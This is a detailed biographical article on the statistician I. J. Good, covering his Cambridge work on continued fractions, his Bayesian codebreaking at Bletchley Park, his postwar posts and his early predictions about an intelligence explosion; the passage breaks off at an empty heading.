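# I. J. Good: his career from Cambridge and Bletchley Park to Virginia Tech

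## Who was I. J. Good, and what did he do as a mathematician at Cambridge?

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was a British mathematician and statistician. He broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, then spent half a century arguing for Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Outside statistics, he is known mostly for a 1965 paper in which he argued that a machine more intelligent than any human would be able to design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

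Good's curriculum vitae, hosted by Virginia Tech (2004), outlines his career. He took a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics in 1941, served at Bletchley until 1945 and lectured at the University of Manchester until 1948. He then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, followed by shorter periods at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States and at Oxford. In 1967 he moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now Virginia Tech, and stayed for the rest of his life. Little in his education pointed towards statistics, and Zabell (2023) notes in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that he did no graduate work in the subject.

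Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, the entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, gives his name at birth as Isidore Jacob Gudak. His parents were Jewish immigrants from the Russian Empire, and his father, a watchmaker, became a dealer in antique jewellery near the British Museum. Much of what is known about Good's early life comes from an interview, Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*. Good said there that the shop became "Good's Cameo Corner" because a drunken sign writer could not spell "Goodack". He dropped Isidore because he disliked it, and because posters all over London were advertising a play called *The Virtuous Isidore*, which together with his surname was "too much of a good thing". He attended the Haberdashers' Aske's school in Hampstead from 1928 to 1935, where his teachers soon gave him books instead of lecturing him. He had made his favourite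 discovery earlier, at nine, while in bed with diphtheria. He looked for a fraction whose square is exactly 2, kept missing by one (7² is twice 5², less 1), and eventually proved that no such fraction exists. At thirteen he worked out proof by induction from a puzzle book. The evidence for all this is his word, and his curriculum vitae acknowledges that he "cannot legally prove these statements but he can defend them".

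Jesus College, Cambridge, made Good a Major Scholar in 1934. Zabell dates the start of his undergraduate studies to that year, while Banks gives 1935. The later date looks right, since it fits both his last year at school and a three-year course ending with his degree in 1938. He chose Jesus partly because boys from his school tended to go there, and later thought that Trinity, the stronger college for mathematics, would have suited him better. One of his lecturers, J. C. Burkill, told him years later that his homework was the best any student had ever handed in, and Cox records that he took a first. Cambridge still humbled him a little, because his name had been a synonym for mathematics at school and he now met people as good as he was. He wondered whether he had played too much chess. He was county champion in 1939.

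He stayed on for research under two pure mathematicians, A. S. Besicovitch, a Russian analyst, and G. H. Hardy, the leading English mathematician of his generation. The sources describe the supervision differently. The curriculum vitae lists Besicovitch beside the Smith's Prize of 1940, a Cambridge award for mathematical essays by graduate students, and Hardy beside the doctorate of 1941. Cox broadly agrees, writing that Good worked for the doctorate first with Besicovitch and then with Hardy. Zabell calls the supervision joint, which seems to be shorthand for the same sequence.

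How far the prize essay and the thesis overlapped is less clear. Cox describes the thesis as a study of notions of fractional dimension. MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, gives its title as *The topological concept of partial dimension based on the ideas of Henri Lebesgue*, which suggests a broader subject than the essay's continued fractions. When Good talked to Banks about his results on continued fractions, he connected them with the prize.

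### Continued fractions and fractional dimension

Good came to the subject through a trick with digits. Mathematicians use Lebesgue measure to define the total length of a set of numbers on a line, but some sets are so irregular that they have no length in this sense. Good imagined taking such a set, written in ordinary decimals, and reading the same digits in base 11. The eleventh digit never appears in the new numbers, so they lie within a fraction (10/11)ⁿ of the line after n places, and this fraction approaches zero as n grows. The new set therefore has length zero, which makes it measurable. Good told Besicovitch that this was a swindle. Besicovitch replied that one could avoid it with a finer measure, due to Felix Hausdorff, and suggested that Good try that measure on continued fractions.

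Hausdorff's idea distinguishes between sets that all have length zero. One covers the set with small intervals, raises the length of each to some power s, and adds up the results, choosing the cover that makes the total as low as possible. As the intervals shrink, the total grows to infinity if s is too small and falls to zero if s is too large. The value of s between these two cases is the set's fractional (or Hausdorff) dimension. A line segment of length 1 needs n intervals of length 1/n, for a total of n × (1/n)ˢ, so its dimension is 1. The numbers that avoid one digit in base 11 need 10ⁿ intervals of length 1/11ⁿ, so their dimension is the value of s for which 11ˢ = 10, about 0.96. This is slightly less than the dimension of a line and well above that of a set of isolated points, which is 0.

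A continued fraction writes a number between 0 and 1 in the form

x = 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + 1/(a₃ + …)))

where a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the partial quotients, are positive whole numbers. To find them, take the reciprocal of x, set aside the whole-number part, and do the same again with what is left. The reciprocal of √2 − 1, or 0.4142…, is 2.4142…; set aside the 2 and 0.4142… is back, so every partial quotient of this number is 2. Stopping the process early gives the approximations 1/2, 2/5 and 5/12. Add 1 to each and they become 3/2, 7/5 and 17/12, the same kind of near miss that Good had turned up in bed at the age of nine.

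Every irrational number between 0 and 1 has exactly one continued fraction expansion, so any rule about partial quotients defines a set of numbers, and one can ask what dimension that set has. Good first considered the set of numbers whose partial quotients tend to infinity and proved that its dimension is 1/2.

The value 1/2 comes from how fast the intervals shrink. If a number's first quotient is a, the number lies between 1/(a + 1) and 1/a, an interval of length roughly 1/a². Raising these lengths to the power s gives terms of about 1/a²ˢ, and their sum over every a from some large number M upwards is finite only if s is greater than 1/2. For any such s, a large enough M makes the sum as small as one likes, so the covering total shrinks with every further quotient.

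Good backed this with explicit bounds, which Tang (2025), in *Hausdorff dimension of sets of continued fractions with unbounded partial quotients*, restates. If every quotient is at least M, and M is 20 or more, the dimension lies between

1/2 + 1/(2 log(M + 2)) and 1/2 + log log(M − 1)/(2 log(M − 1)).

For M = 20, the dimension is between 0.66 and 0.68; for M = 1,000,000, it is between about 0.54 and 0.60. Both bounds fall very slowly to 1/2 as M grows. Changing finitely many quotients doesn't change the dimension, so it doesn't matter how late a number's quotients start to grow, and the numbers whose quotients tend to infinity have dimension 1/2. Good also got 1/2 for the numbers whose quotients exceed every geometric progression infinitely often, even if they don't grow steadily. Tang later used Good's strategy to show that the dimension is still 1/2 when only every second quotient has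 to tend to infinity.

His other well-known result concerns the numbers whose partial quotients are all 1 or 2. Good described to Banks how to generate them by starting with a number, adding 1 or 2 at random, taking the reciprocal, and repeating. He put the dimension at about 0.53. The Czech mathematician Vojtěch Jarník had shown only that it was more than 1/4. *Rigorous effective bounds on the Hausdorff dimension of continued fraction Cantor sets* (Jenkinson and Pollicott, 2016) reports that Good showed it lies between 0.5306 and 0.5320, while *On metric, dynamical, probabilistic and fractal phenomena* (2015) attributes to him the wider bounds 0.5194 and 0.5433. Both ranges contain the true value, 0.53128..., which Jenkinson and Pollicott proved to a hundred decimal places with a computer.

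### From the reserve list to Bletchley Park

Britain had been at war since September 1939, but the army had not called Good up. He was on what he knew as the reserve list, which the government used to hold back mathematicians, physicists and others in case it needed them elsewhere. There had been no such list in the First World War, and Good mentioned to Banks the physicist Henry Moseley, who used X-rays to determine the atomic numbers of the elements and died in battle. A mathematician interviewed in 2012 for Bletchley Park remembered a Central Register of scientists, run by C. P. Snow and used to decide who should go where. This may well be the system Good meant. The codebreakers also had their own "emergency list", on which they had put 24 Cambridge academics, including Alan Turing, before the war, according to the National WWII Museum's *Alan Turing and the Hidden Heroes of Bletchley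 Park*.

In 1941 Good had two job offers, neither described in much detail. Bernard Scott, a chess friend who was being considered for the same work, guessed that one involved secret ciphers, and Good thought German ciphers sounded the more romantic choice. He learned only later that the other job was in radar. Scott also advised him to wear his scarf inside his coat at the interview to look less like an undergraduate. Good may already have been inclined toward ciphers, since the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* describes him making and breaking simple codes for fun as a teenager.

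One of the three interviewers was Hugh Alexander, twice British chess champion. Good knew him from a chess club in the John Lewis store in London, where they played rapid games. Good could hold his own in these, though by his own account he would have lost a serious game. Alexander could also judge Good's mathematics. *In Memoriam*, NSA's memoir of Alexander, records that he had taken a first in mathematics at Cambridge and that Hardy thought he could have made a career of it. According to *In Memoriam*, he had become Turing's second in command in March 1941 in Hut 8, which worked on German naval ciphers and was short of graduate mathematicians.

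Spartacus Educational's *Jack Good* says that Alexander suggested Good, and Gordon Welchman, another senior codebreaker, interviewed him. The two versions could both be true if Welchman was also on the panel, but Good named Alexander. In either version, acquaintance helped. Shiu (2024), in *The legacy of Bletchley Park on UK mathematics*, finds that mathematicians often ended up there through existing connections. The organisation also liked to recruit chess players, believing that they and mathematicians had an aptitude for the work. A week or two before he started, Good met the chess master Stuart Milner-Barry at a match and asked him whether he was working on German ciphers. Milner-Barry was, but he replied, "No, my address is Room 47, Foreign Office." Good reported for duty on 27 May 1941, and Alexander met him at the station.

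### Probability as degree of belief

Good's reading in the philosophy of probability was more useful at Bletchley than any theorem about continued fractions. He told Banks that he had already read John Maynard Keynes and some of Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who had built a system of statistics on similar foundations. Zabell adds the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a Victorian school algebra textbook to these early influences. He considers them all mathematical and philosophical rather than practical, and holds that Good learned the practical side from Turing.

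These writers disagreed with most statisticians of the time about what a probability is. On the usual view, it describes things that happen repeatedly. A fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads because about half of a long run of tosses land heads. Cox calls this physical probability and distinguishes it from two other kinds. A probability may be how strongly a rational person ought to believe a statement, given certain information, which was roughly Keynes's and Jeffreys's view. Or it may be how strongly one particular person believes it, where that person can differ from others but has to be self-consistent. Ramsey held this last view, and Good went on to develop it. On either of the last two views, one can give a probability to something that is already settled but unknown, such as which of several keys locked a particular door.

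The idea was out of favour in Britain. Zabell says it was almost totally eclipsed, which he attributes to attacks by the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. According to Good, the statistician Maurice Bartlett did not want Jeffreys's approach taught at Cambridge alongside the orthodox methods because he feared it would confuse the students.

Anyone who treats probability as belief needs a rule for changing it, and Bayes' theorem is the rule. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose some evidence E turns up. Bayes' theorem says that the new probability of H is its old probability, times the probability of E if H is true, divided by the overall probability of E. The same goes for "not H". Divide one equation by the other and the overall probability of E, usually the awkward part,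 cancels:

P(H | E)/P(not H | E) = P(H)/P(not H) × P(E | H)/P(E | not H)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the evidence. The right-hand side is the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose there are 101 bags of balls that look the same. In one of them 60% of the balls are red, and in each of the other hundred only 3% are. If someone picks a bag at random, the odds that it is the special one are 1 to 100. A ball drawn from it is red. This is 20 times as probable with the special bag as with any other, so the Bayes factor is 20 and the odds become 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. The probability that it is the special bag is still only one in six. If the ball is put back, the bag is shaken and a second draw is also red, the odds are multiplied by 20 again, to 4 to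 1 in favour.

Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had published the formula, though not in terms of odds. Good noticed that Jeffreys, in his book, nearly always gave the hypothesis a prior probability of one half. This makes the prior odds 1 to 1, so the final odds equal the Bayes factor. Good suspected that Jeffreys did this for what Good called political reasons, to avoid looking subjective to readers who distrusted the method. With the bags it would be a bad mistake, because one red ball would seem to put the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of the special bag when they are really 5 to 1 against.

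## What did Good contribute at Bletchley Park?

Good arrived at Bletchley Park on the day the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck*. At the station, Alexander told him that Hut 8 was just beginning to break the naval version of Enigma, the cipher machine of the German armed forces. Turing had taken up the naval cipher in 1939, when nobody else at Bletchley was working on it, and later said he did so because he could "have it all to myself". Turing's method was just coming into regular use when Good joined. As Zabell points out, Good was therefore too late to contribute anything fundamental to it, but he soon found ways to make it quicker.

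### Banburismus and the deciban

An Enigma machine has three wheels that scramble the alphabet. The right-hand wheel turns one step with every letter, so each letter of a message goes through a different scrambling. The German army chose its three wheels from a set of five, which gives 60 wheel orders, while the navy chose from eight, which gives 336. Bletchley tested wheel orders on the Bombe, an electromechanical machine that needed about 20 minutes for each, so testing all the naval orders would have taken one Bombe 112 hours. Banburismus was Turing's pencil-and-paper method for identifying the right-hand wheel beforehand. When it worked, only 42 orders remained, which one Bombe could test in 14 hours.

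The method relied on a notch in each wheel, which made the wheel to its left move one step. On five of the eight wheels the notch came at a different letter, so anyone who found out where the middle wheel moved also knew which wheel was on the right. If one message starts with the wheels at AAA and another with them at AAH, the first machine's right-hand wheel reaches H after seven letters. If the middle wheel hasn't moved, the two machines are then in the same position and will scramble letters identically from there on. But if the right-hand wheel is wheel 2, whose notch comes at E, the middle wheel has moved and the positions differ.

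Codebreakers call two stretches of cipher "in depth" if the machine was in the same positions for both. They can recognise depth by counting the places where the two stretches have the same letter. Two unenciphered German naval messages, written one above the other, match at about one place in 17, against one in 26 for random letters. Messages in depth are scrambled identically, so these matches survive encipherment. Hut 8 usually didn't know how far apart the two starting positions were, because the operators enciphered those as well, so it had to try 50 alignments for each pair of messages.

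Each place where the letters match has a Bayes factor of 26/17, or about 1.53, in favour of depth, and each place where they differ has a factor of about 0.98. Multiplying hundreds of such numbers by hand is slow, so Turing added their logarithms instead. Good (1979) explains in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that the units were the ban, which is a factor of ten, and the deciban, which is a tenth of a ban. The name comes from Banbury, the town where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for the work. The philosopher Charles Peirce had called the logarithm of the Bayes factor "weight of evidence" in 1878, but Turing did not know this.

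In decibans, a match scores about +1.85 and a mismatch about −0.093. Naval messages had at most 200 letters, and two of that length, correctly aligned, should match in about 12 places. This gives 12 × 1.85 − 188 × 0.093, or 4.7 decibans, a Bayes factor of only about 3. With 50 alignments to choose from, the odds against any one of them start at 49 to 1, or −17 decibans, so counting single letters was far from enough. Turing therefore gave extra credit to runs of matching letters, because common words make a three-letter match far more likely in genuine depth than single-letter frequencies would suggest. Good later refined this scoring, and Alexander jokingly called the result ROMSING, for "Resources Of Modern Science".

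Adding scores also let the codebreakers stop as soon as the total was high or low enough to decide. Statisticians now call this sequential analysis, and Turing was one of several people who invented it independently during the war. He also calculated in advance how much the evidence was likely to vary. If the scores of correct alignments follow a bell-shaped curve, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their average. If the average is 9 decibans, the standard deviation is also about 9, so roughly one correct alignment in six would score below zero and look wrong.

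### Half-decibans and dummy letters

When Good arrived, Hut 8 was working out scores to a tenth of a deciban. He first thought of dropping the decimal point, then saw that rounding to the nearest half-deciban would save more time. A score of 3.6 decibans, a Bayes factor of about 2.3, became 7 half-decibans, rounded from 7.2. Most scores now had a single digit, which made them quicker to write down and much easier to add. The rounding changes a Bayes factor by at most 6%, and Good calculated that the expected loss of information was small. He told Banks that the change "must have saved half the time" spent on Banburismus. This is Good's own estimate, which Zabell repeats from Good's accounts.

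The evidence for his other early discovery is better. Before Hut 8 could use Banburismus, it had to strip a layer of encipherment from the indicator, the short group of letters that told the receiver how to set the wheels. To make an indicator, the operator picked two three-letter groups from a book and added two dummy letters of his own choice. He wrote the eight letters in two rows of four and replaced each vertical pair using a printed table. The codebreakers had reconstructed the nine tables with the help of a capture at sea, but they needed to know which one was in force.

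Turing had a statistical method for this, based on the operators' habit of choosing certain groups, such as those at the top of a page. It was the origin of what statisticians now call the Good–Turing estimator. But operators crossed out each group after using it, so the popular ones ran out and the method gradually stopped working. On a night shift, Good noticed that the dummy letters weren't random either, because people who are asked to pick a letter at random have favourites. When the codebreakers deciphered the indicators with each table in turn, the right table would produce more of these favourites than expected by chance. About twenty messages were enough to identify it.

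Good wrote in 1993 that he did not think the discovery very important. Later that year Joan Murray, who had worked with him in Hut 8, wrote to correct him. She said the discovery had become the regular way to identify the table quickly, after the older method had proved unsatisfactory.

Good also worked on *Offizier* messages, which German officers enciphered a second time. According to Hugh Sebag-Montefiore's *Enigma: The Battle for the Code*, Good tried to break one for a whole night shift without success, then dreamed that the operator had applied the two encipherments in the wrong order. He tried this when he was back at work and read the message. Alexander wrote in his 1945 internal history of Hut 8 that Good, shortly before leaving, used punched-card machinery to break a difficult day of U-boat *Offizier* traffic, with more than 20 possible set-ups to choose from. Alexander thought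 this technically interesting but of no great importance. Overall, however, he credited Good with "a considerable amount of the most valuable statistical work" in the hut.

### Tunny and the Newmanry

By September 1943 the Allies had enough fast Bombes to do without Banburismus, so Hut 8 gave it up. Good moved to Max Newman's section, the Newmanry. He later dated the move first to October and then to April. Zabell accepted April in an essay printed with *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), the scholarly edition of a secret report that Good helped write in 1945. Zabell has since settled on September, the month Alexander gave in 1945. September is the safer date because Alexander was running Hut 8 when Good left.

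The Newmanry attacked Tunny, a cipher machine that the German army attached to its teleprinters. It encrypted long messages between generals, and occasionally from Hitler. A teleprinter represents each letter by five binary digits, and Tunny added another digit to each of the five without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The letter A is 11000. If the machine supplied 10010, the sum was 01010, which is R. Adding 10010 again gives back A, so the receiver needed only a machine with the same settings. The added digits came from ten wheels. Five of them, which the British called chi wheels, moved with every letter. Two more wheels controlled the other five, the psi wheels, which either all moved or all stood still.

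Codebreakers at Bletchley worked this out without seeing the machine. On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a long message twice on the same settings, with small changes such as different abbreviations. John Tiltman, the chief military codebreaker, recovered the text and nearly 4,000 letters of what the machine had added to it. By early 1942 William Tutte, a young Cambridge chemistry graduate, had deduced the machine's entire structure from those letters. That summer another section, under Major Ralph Tester, began to read current messages by hand. It could use a method of Turing's based on the change from each digit to the next.

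In November 1942 Tutte also found the statistical attack that became the Newmanry's main work. Because the psi wheels moved together, a certain combination of digits took one value slightly more often than the other, but the chi wheels hid this bias. The first two chi wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gives 1,271 joint settings. Removing the effect of these wheels at each setting in turn and counting digits would reveal the bias only at the right setting. This took far too long by hand, so Newman suggested electronic counters, and in December he got his own section to develop them. According to Good, Newman's first two cryptanalysts were Donald Michie, who had recently left school, and Good himself. The 2015 edition gives them in that order.

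Newman's first machine arrived in June 1943. It compared two loops of punched paper tape, and its operators named it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. The tapes stretched, and because the machine did not print its counts, the operators had to write them down in a hurry. Good remembered diagnosing some faults by sound and others by smell "when it was trying to catch fire". He insisted that anything unchecked was wrong, and called this Good's law.

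Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office Research Station, replaced one of the tapes with electronic circuits that generated the wheel patterns inside the machine. The result, Colossus, went into operation in February 1944. Good said it had about 2,500 valves, and like most people he had doubted that so many could work together. Flowers knew that valves rarely fail if they are left on. Good later calculated that Colossus could sometimes perform a hundred billion binary operations before a noticeable error.

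The section started in a single room with one cryptanalyst besides Newman, two engineers and 16 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. After three months it was finding the chi settings of two or three messages a week. In the last week of March 1945 it found those of 358 messages, and in May 1945 it had 26 cryptanalysts, 28 engineers, 273 servicewomen and ten Colossi.

### Weighing a good score

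The machines produced scores, and the staff had to decide how far to trust them. Before Hut 8's methods arrived, the Newmanry overestimated the odds that a high-scoring setting was right. For example, the best of the 1,271 settings might score four standard deviations above average, which a wrong setting does only once in 30,000 trials. The staff would divide 30,000 by 1,271, get odds of about 23 to 1 that the setting was right, and persevere with the message. Good and colleagues wrote in 1945 that the true odds were more like 3 to 1.

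The error was to consider how rarely a wrong setting would score so well without considering how often the right setting would get that score. Zabell takes a message of 1,080 digits in which the right setting gives the favoured digit 55% of the time. A score of 606 is then four standard deviations above the 540 expected by chance. Its Bayes factor is about 2,500, far below 30,000. Since there are 1,270 wrong settings, the odds that the setting is right are only about 2 to 1. Zabell also simulated the complete calculation a thousand times, using the scores of all the settings, and the average odds were 2.97 to 1, almost exactly the figure in the 1945 report.

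According to the report, the mistake was made before the deciban "had been brought over from Hut 8". Zabell now assumes that Good brought it, but wrote in an earlier essay that it might have been Turing, who also advised on Tunny.

Good also worked on finding the patterns of 0s and 1s on the wheels, which the Germans changed monthly at first and daily from August 1944. To find them, the Newmanry drew up a table with one row for each of the 41 positions of the first chi wheel and one column for each of the 31 positions of the second. Each entry recorded which way the bias went when the wheels stood in those two positions. Starting from a guess at one wheel's pattern, the codebreakers used the table to work out the most likely pattern on the other, then corrected the first, and repeated these steps until neither pattern changed. In February 1944 Good and Michie found a way to recover wheel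 patterns with Colossus, which its designers had intended for finding settings.

### Who deserves the credit?

After Germany surrendered, Good, Michie and Geoffrey Timms, a mathematician who had joined in 1944, compiled the *General Report on Tunny*. It runs to about 500 pages and remained secret until 2000. The report rarely identifies who had which idea, which limits what would otherwise be the best evidence of Good's work in the Newmanry. Whitfield Diffie and J. V. Field, who introduce the 2015 edition, consider the three men largely editors, because much of the text comes from papers by other members of the section. They presume that Good contributed the heavily mathematical parts. Good said in a July 1945 letter that Timms was writing the part on machines.

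Good made larger claims in his curriculum vitae, where he said that he had helped to specify the second Colossus and produced more than half the theory for its use. His work with Michie on wheel patterns makes it plausible that he had a say in what the later machines should do. In a 1973 account for GCHQ, D. C. Horwood, one of the Post Office engineers, credited others with building the machines. He gave Flowers the main credit for the original design, and said that A. W. M. Coombs had helped to design the later models and supervised their production.

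The report gives no names, so it cannot be used to verify the claim that Good contributed "more than half the theory". Zabell thinks many of the more advanced statistical innovations were probably Good's. But the basic attack was Tutte's, and both the deciban and the idea of working with changes between digits came from Turing. The claim is plausible only for the statistics that the section built on Tutte's and Turing's work.

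One of Good's recollections is hard to reconcile with the dates. He told Banks that Heath Robinson's occasional successes, which he attributed partly to statistical work by Michie and himself, were enough to justify a better machine. Those successes may have strengthened the case for more Colossi, but they can't explain the first, because Flowers's team began designing it in February 1943. That was four months before Heath Robinson was delivered and, by Alexander's dating, seven months before Good joined the section. Newman originated the idea of using electronic machines.

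### Turing's influence and the long silence

Good said he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, and he always credited Turing with the ideas he was developing. He told Banks that weight of evidence had been "an obsession of mine ever since". Turing also introduced him to the discrete Fourier transform, a way of breaking a sequence of numbers into regular waves, which Good later used in about twenty publications. The two played Go, which Turing had taught him, and talked about whether machines could think.

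Turing had worked out for himself how evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis. One morning Good asked him whether this wasn't really Bayes' theorem, and Turing said, "I suppose so." The *General Report* also mentions that Good had to point this out. A wartime paper by Turing, which GCHQ released in 2012, provides evidence of Turing's side of the work that doesn't depend on Good. In it, Turing applies Bayes factors to four kinds of cipher problem.

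For thirty years Good could say only that he had worked for the Foreign Office, and the secrecy extended to the statistical methods he had used. During the war he described the use of Bayes factors and their logarithms to the statistician George Barnard, at Barnard's home in London, but only because the third person present had just left the room. Barnard was already using much the same method to check manufactured goods. In a 1950 book Good traced the word "deciban" to the decibel of acoustics but did not mention that it also came from Banbury. In 1971 he still could not say that he had used Bayesian methods daily against German ciphers, and at a conference Zabell attended that year, someone in the audience attacked them as pure theory with no practical use.

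Britain lifted its ban on discussing the codebreaking in 1974. Good first spoke publicly about Bletchley in April 1976, in a lecture at the National Physical Laboratory, and the Cabinet Office cleared the printed version that June. It covers the machines and the people but no cryptanalysis, because nobody had told him he could discuss it. His caution was sensible, since Gordon Welchman, who had run the section for army and air force Enigma, lost his security clearance after publishing a book in 1982 without submitting it for review. In his 1979 paper on Turing's statistics, Good mentioned "an important classified process called Banburismus" but did not say what it was for. He did not describe in print how the dummy letters had given away the tables until the 1990s, about fifty years after the night shift on which he noticed the letters.

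## Why did Good change posts so often between 1945 and 1967, and what did he write about machines?

Good held five posts in the 22 years between Bletchley Park and Virginia. He moved for various reasons, mostly after 1959. He left Manchester by choice, gave up GCHQ for a chair that he then declined, and spent the next eight years in shorter appointments. The posts and dates below come from his curriculum vitae, and most of the reasons come from what he told Banks.

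| Years | Post | Why he left |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–48 | Lecturer in mathematics and electronic computing, University of Manchester | Disliked lecturing; a publisher rejected his book; the Cold War |
| 1948–59 | GCHQ | Accepted a chair in Chicago, then declined it |
| 1959–62 | Admiralty Research Laboratory | Not known |
| 1962–64 | Consultant, Institute for Defense Analyses | A friend invited him to apply to Oxford |
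| 1964–67 | Senior Research Fellow, Trinity College, Oxford, and Atlas Computer Laboratory | The three-year appointment was ending; he found Oxford "a bit stiff" |

### The Manchester computer

Max Newman, for whom Good had worked on Colossus, became a professor at Manchester after the war and got a grant to build an electronic computer. He hired Good to lecture on pure mathematics and to help think about the machine. Good told Banks that he "didn't do much" on the project, but he wrote about 90 pages of notes, some of which went to Newman and to the engineers, Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn. One note, from 1947, was titled "The Baby Machine". Baby was also the nickname of the small experimental computer that the engineers finished the following year.

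The notes may have mattered more than Good let on. Williams later admitted that he and Kilburn had known nothing about computers when they arrived. According to *Genesis of Manchester Baby*, the historian Jack Copeland believes that Kilburn based his first design on ideas from Turing, whose lectures he had attended in London. That design had no accumulator, the central register that holds the running result of a computer's arithmetic. Kilburn then switched to a design with one, which Copeland thinks he learned from Good and Newman. On 21 June 1948 the Baby correctly ran a program written by Kilburn. The University of Manchester's *Historical context* calls this the first time a stored program worked in an all-electronic computer.

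Good called his most original suggestion "machine building". A computer carries out each basic instruction, such as a multiplication, as a series of smaller steps. In microprogramming, which Maurice Wilkes developed at Cambridge, designers store those steps as a tiny program instead of fixing them in the wiring. Good wanted users to be able to rearrange the steps to make new basic instructions that would speed up a particular job. He thought the idea came to him by analogy with Colossus, perhaps before Wilkes had it. He never developed it, and his colleagues ignored it. He also underestimated demand, assuming that one computer could do all the calculations needed in the British Isles.

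Good did not work with Turing at Manchester, although Virginia Tech's obituary says the two men went there together and David McKittrick's obituary in *The Independent* says Good joined Turing there. Turing had gone to the National Physical Laboratory, where he designed a different computer, the ACE. He was still lecturing on it in 1947, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. By Good's account, Newman hired Turing only after Good had left. Good would boast that Manchester had needed two mathematicians, Turing and A. H. Stone, to replace him, though he admitted that the department was growing at the time.

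### From GCHQ to Oxford

Good prepared his Manchester lectures so conscientiously that he feared teaching would leave him no time for research. One student thought him the worst lecturer in the department and another thought him the best. Then Cambridge University Press turned down his book on probability. He never found out who the referee was, but a colleague had seen the manuscript on Harold Jeffreys's desk. Good was discouraged and left the manuscript alone for months, until Donald Michie, his friend from the Newmanry, told him to take a train to Manchester and fetch it. Another publisher brought the book out in 1950. Meanwhile the Cold War was "heating up", and Good thought he would be more useful in government. According to Virginia Tech's obituary, British intelligence also asked him to come back.

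Good's work at GCHQ remains undisclosed. When Banks asked what kinds of mathematics he had been thinking about there, Good replied that it was better not to say anything. The only hint Zabell could find is that Good worked at some point on VENONA, a British and American project to decipher Soviet messages. Good's curriculum vitae lists two government committees from this period, one on communication theory and one on signals and data handling, but not what he did for them.

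Good resigned from GCHQ because he had accepted a full professorship in Chicago, but he then changed his mind for what he called personal reasons. Zabell suggests that his mother was ill. By then GCHQ had replaced him. But the Royal Naval Scientific Service paid GCHQ's scientists, so he was still on its staff, and it found him a place at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. His move in 1959 therefore seems to have resulted more from an administrative oddity than from a career plan. IBM also offered him a job, which he declined after much thought.

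At the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, Good's boss, Richard Leibler, judged people by what they produced and didn't care what hours they kept. Good enjoyed this but would say little about the work, even though much of it was unclassified. The mathematician John Hammersley then invited him to apply for a fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and he was chosen from 123 applicants. He held it jointly with the Atlas Computer Laboratory, whose computer was for a few months the fastest in the world. The laboratory was 16 miles away along a road he considered dangerous for an inexperienced driver, so he worked mostly in college. One day he found someone else using his office at the laboratory. College dinners disappointed him because talking shop was "somewhat taboo" and the conversation turned to things like cricket. In an interview McKittrick quotes, he said he wasn't sorry to leave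 for America.

### The Perceptron and the first "explosion"

During the war, Good and Turing had discussed thinking machines and automatic chess. In January 1958, Good lectured to a philosophy of science group on whether a machine could make probability judgements. IBM then asked him to evaluate the Perceptron. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, hoped to use it to show that a machine could learn to classify shapes without being given definitions of them. Good presented his evaluation in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958, and IBM printed the lecture in June 1959.

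In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) explains how the simplest Perceptron learns. A grid of sensory points feeds a set of "association units" through random connections, and each unit feeds one of two responses. A unit counts its active excitatory connections, subtracts its active inhibitory ones, and multiplies the result by a number called its value. With five excitatory connections active, two inhibitory ones and a value of 1, its output is 3. The experimenter trains the machine by choosing which response to reinforce, which raises the values of the units that led to that response. If the unit's value rises to 2, the same shape on the grid produces an output of 6, so the unit contributes more strongly to the same response.

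Good was unimpressed by the results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and had not properly reported his experiments. Rosenblatt's machine could apparently tell whether a shape was on the left or the right, and there was a rumour that it could distinguish squares from circles. Good thought it might do this without forming any concept of a square, because once it had been shown enough squares, a new one would probably cover nearly the same area as an earlier one. He listed Rosenblatt's contributions as a good name that had attracted publicity and a $100,000 grant, a lot of thought about artificial neurons with inhibition, and an attempt at theorems that might encourage mathematicians to do better. He still supported the research, along with work on programs for logic, geometry and chess.

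Near the end of the lecture, Good predicted that once someone had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good published this argument, the one for which he is best known, six years before the 1965 paper.

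He also thought that the change might be sudden, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size. The world could then go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore valued work on ordinary computers, where progress would be more gradual and give people time to adapt. Assuming that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century, which he considered more likely than not, he guessed that it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. Counting from the lecture, that means between about 1972 and 1989.

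Good returned to the social consequences in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of what he called partly baked ideas. He was its general editor, and the biologist John Maynard Smith handled the biology. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane withdrew his piece because the publisher had given more prominence to the novelist Arthur Koestler as a "scientist". *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, quotes Good's own chapter. Good expected intelligent machines to give useful political and economic advice, and thought they would have to, to make up for problems they had caused. He predicted overpopulation, because machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots.

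### The first ultraintelligent machine

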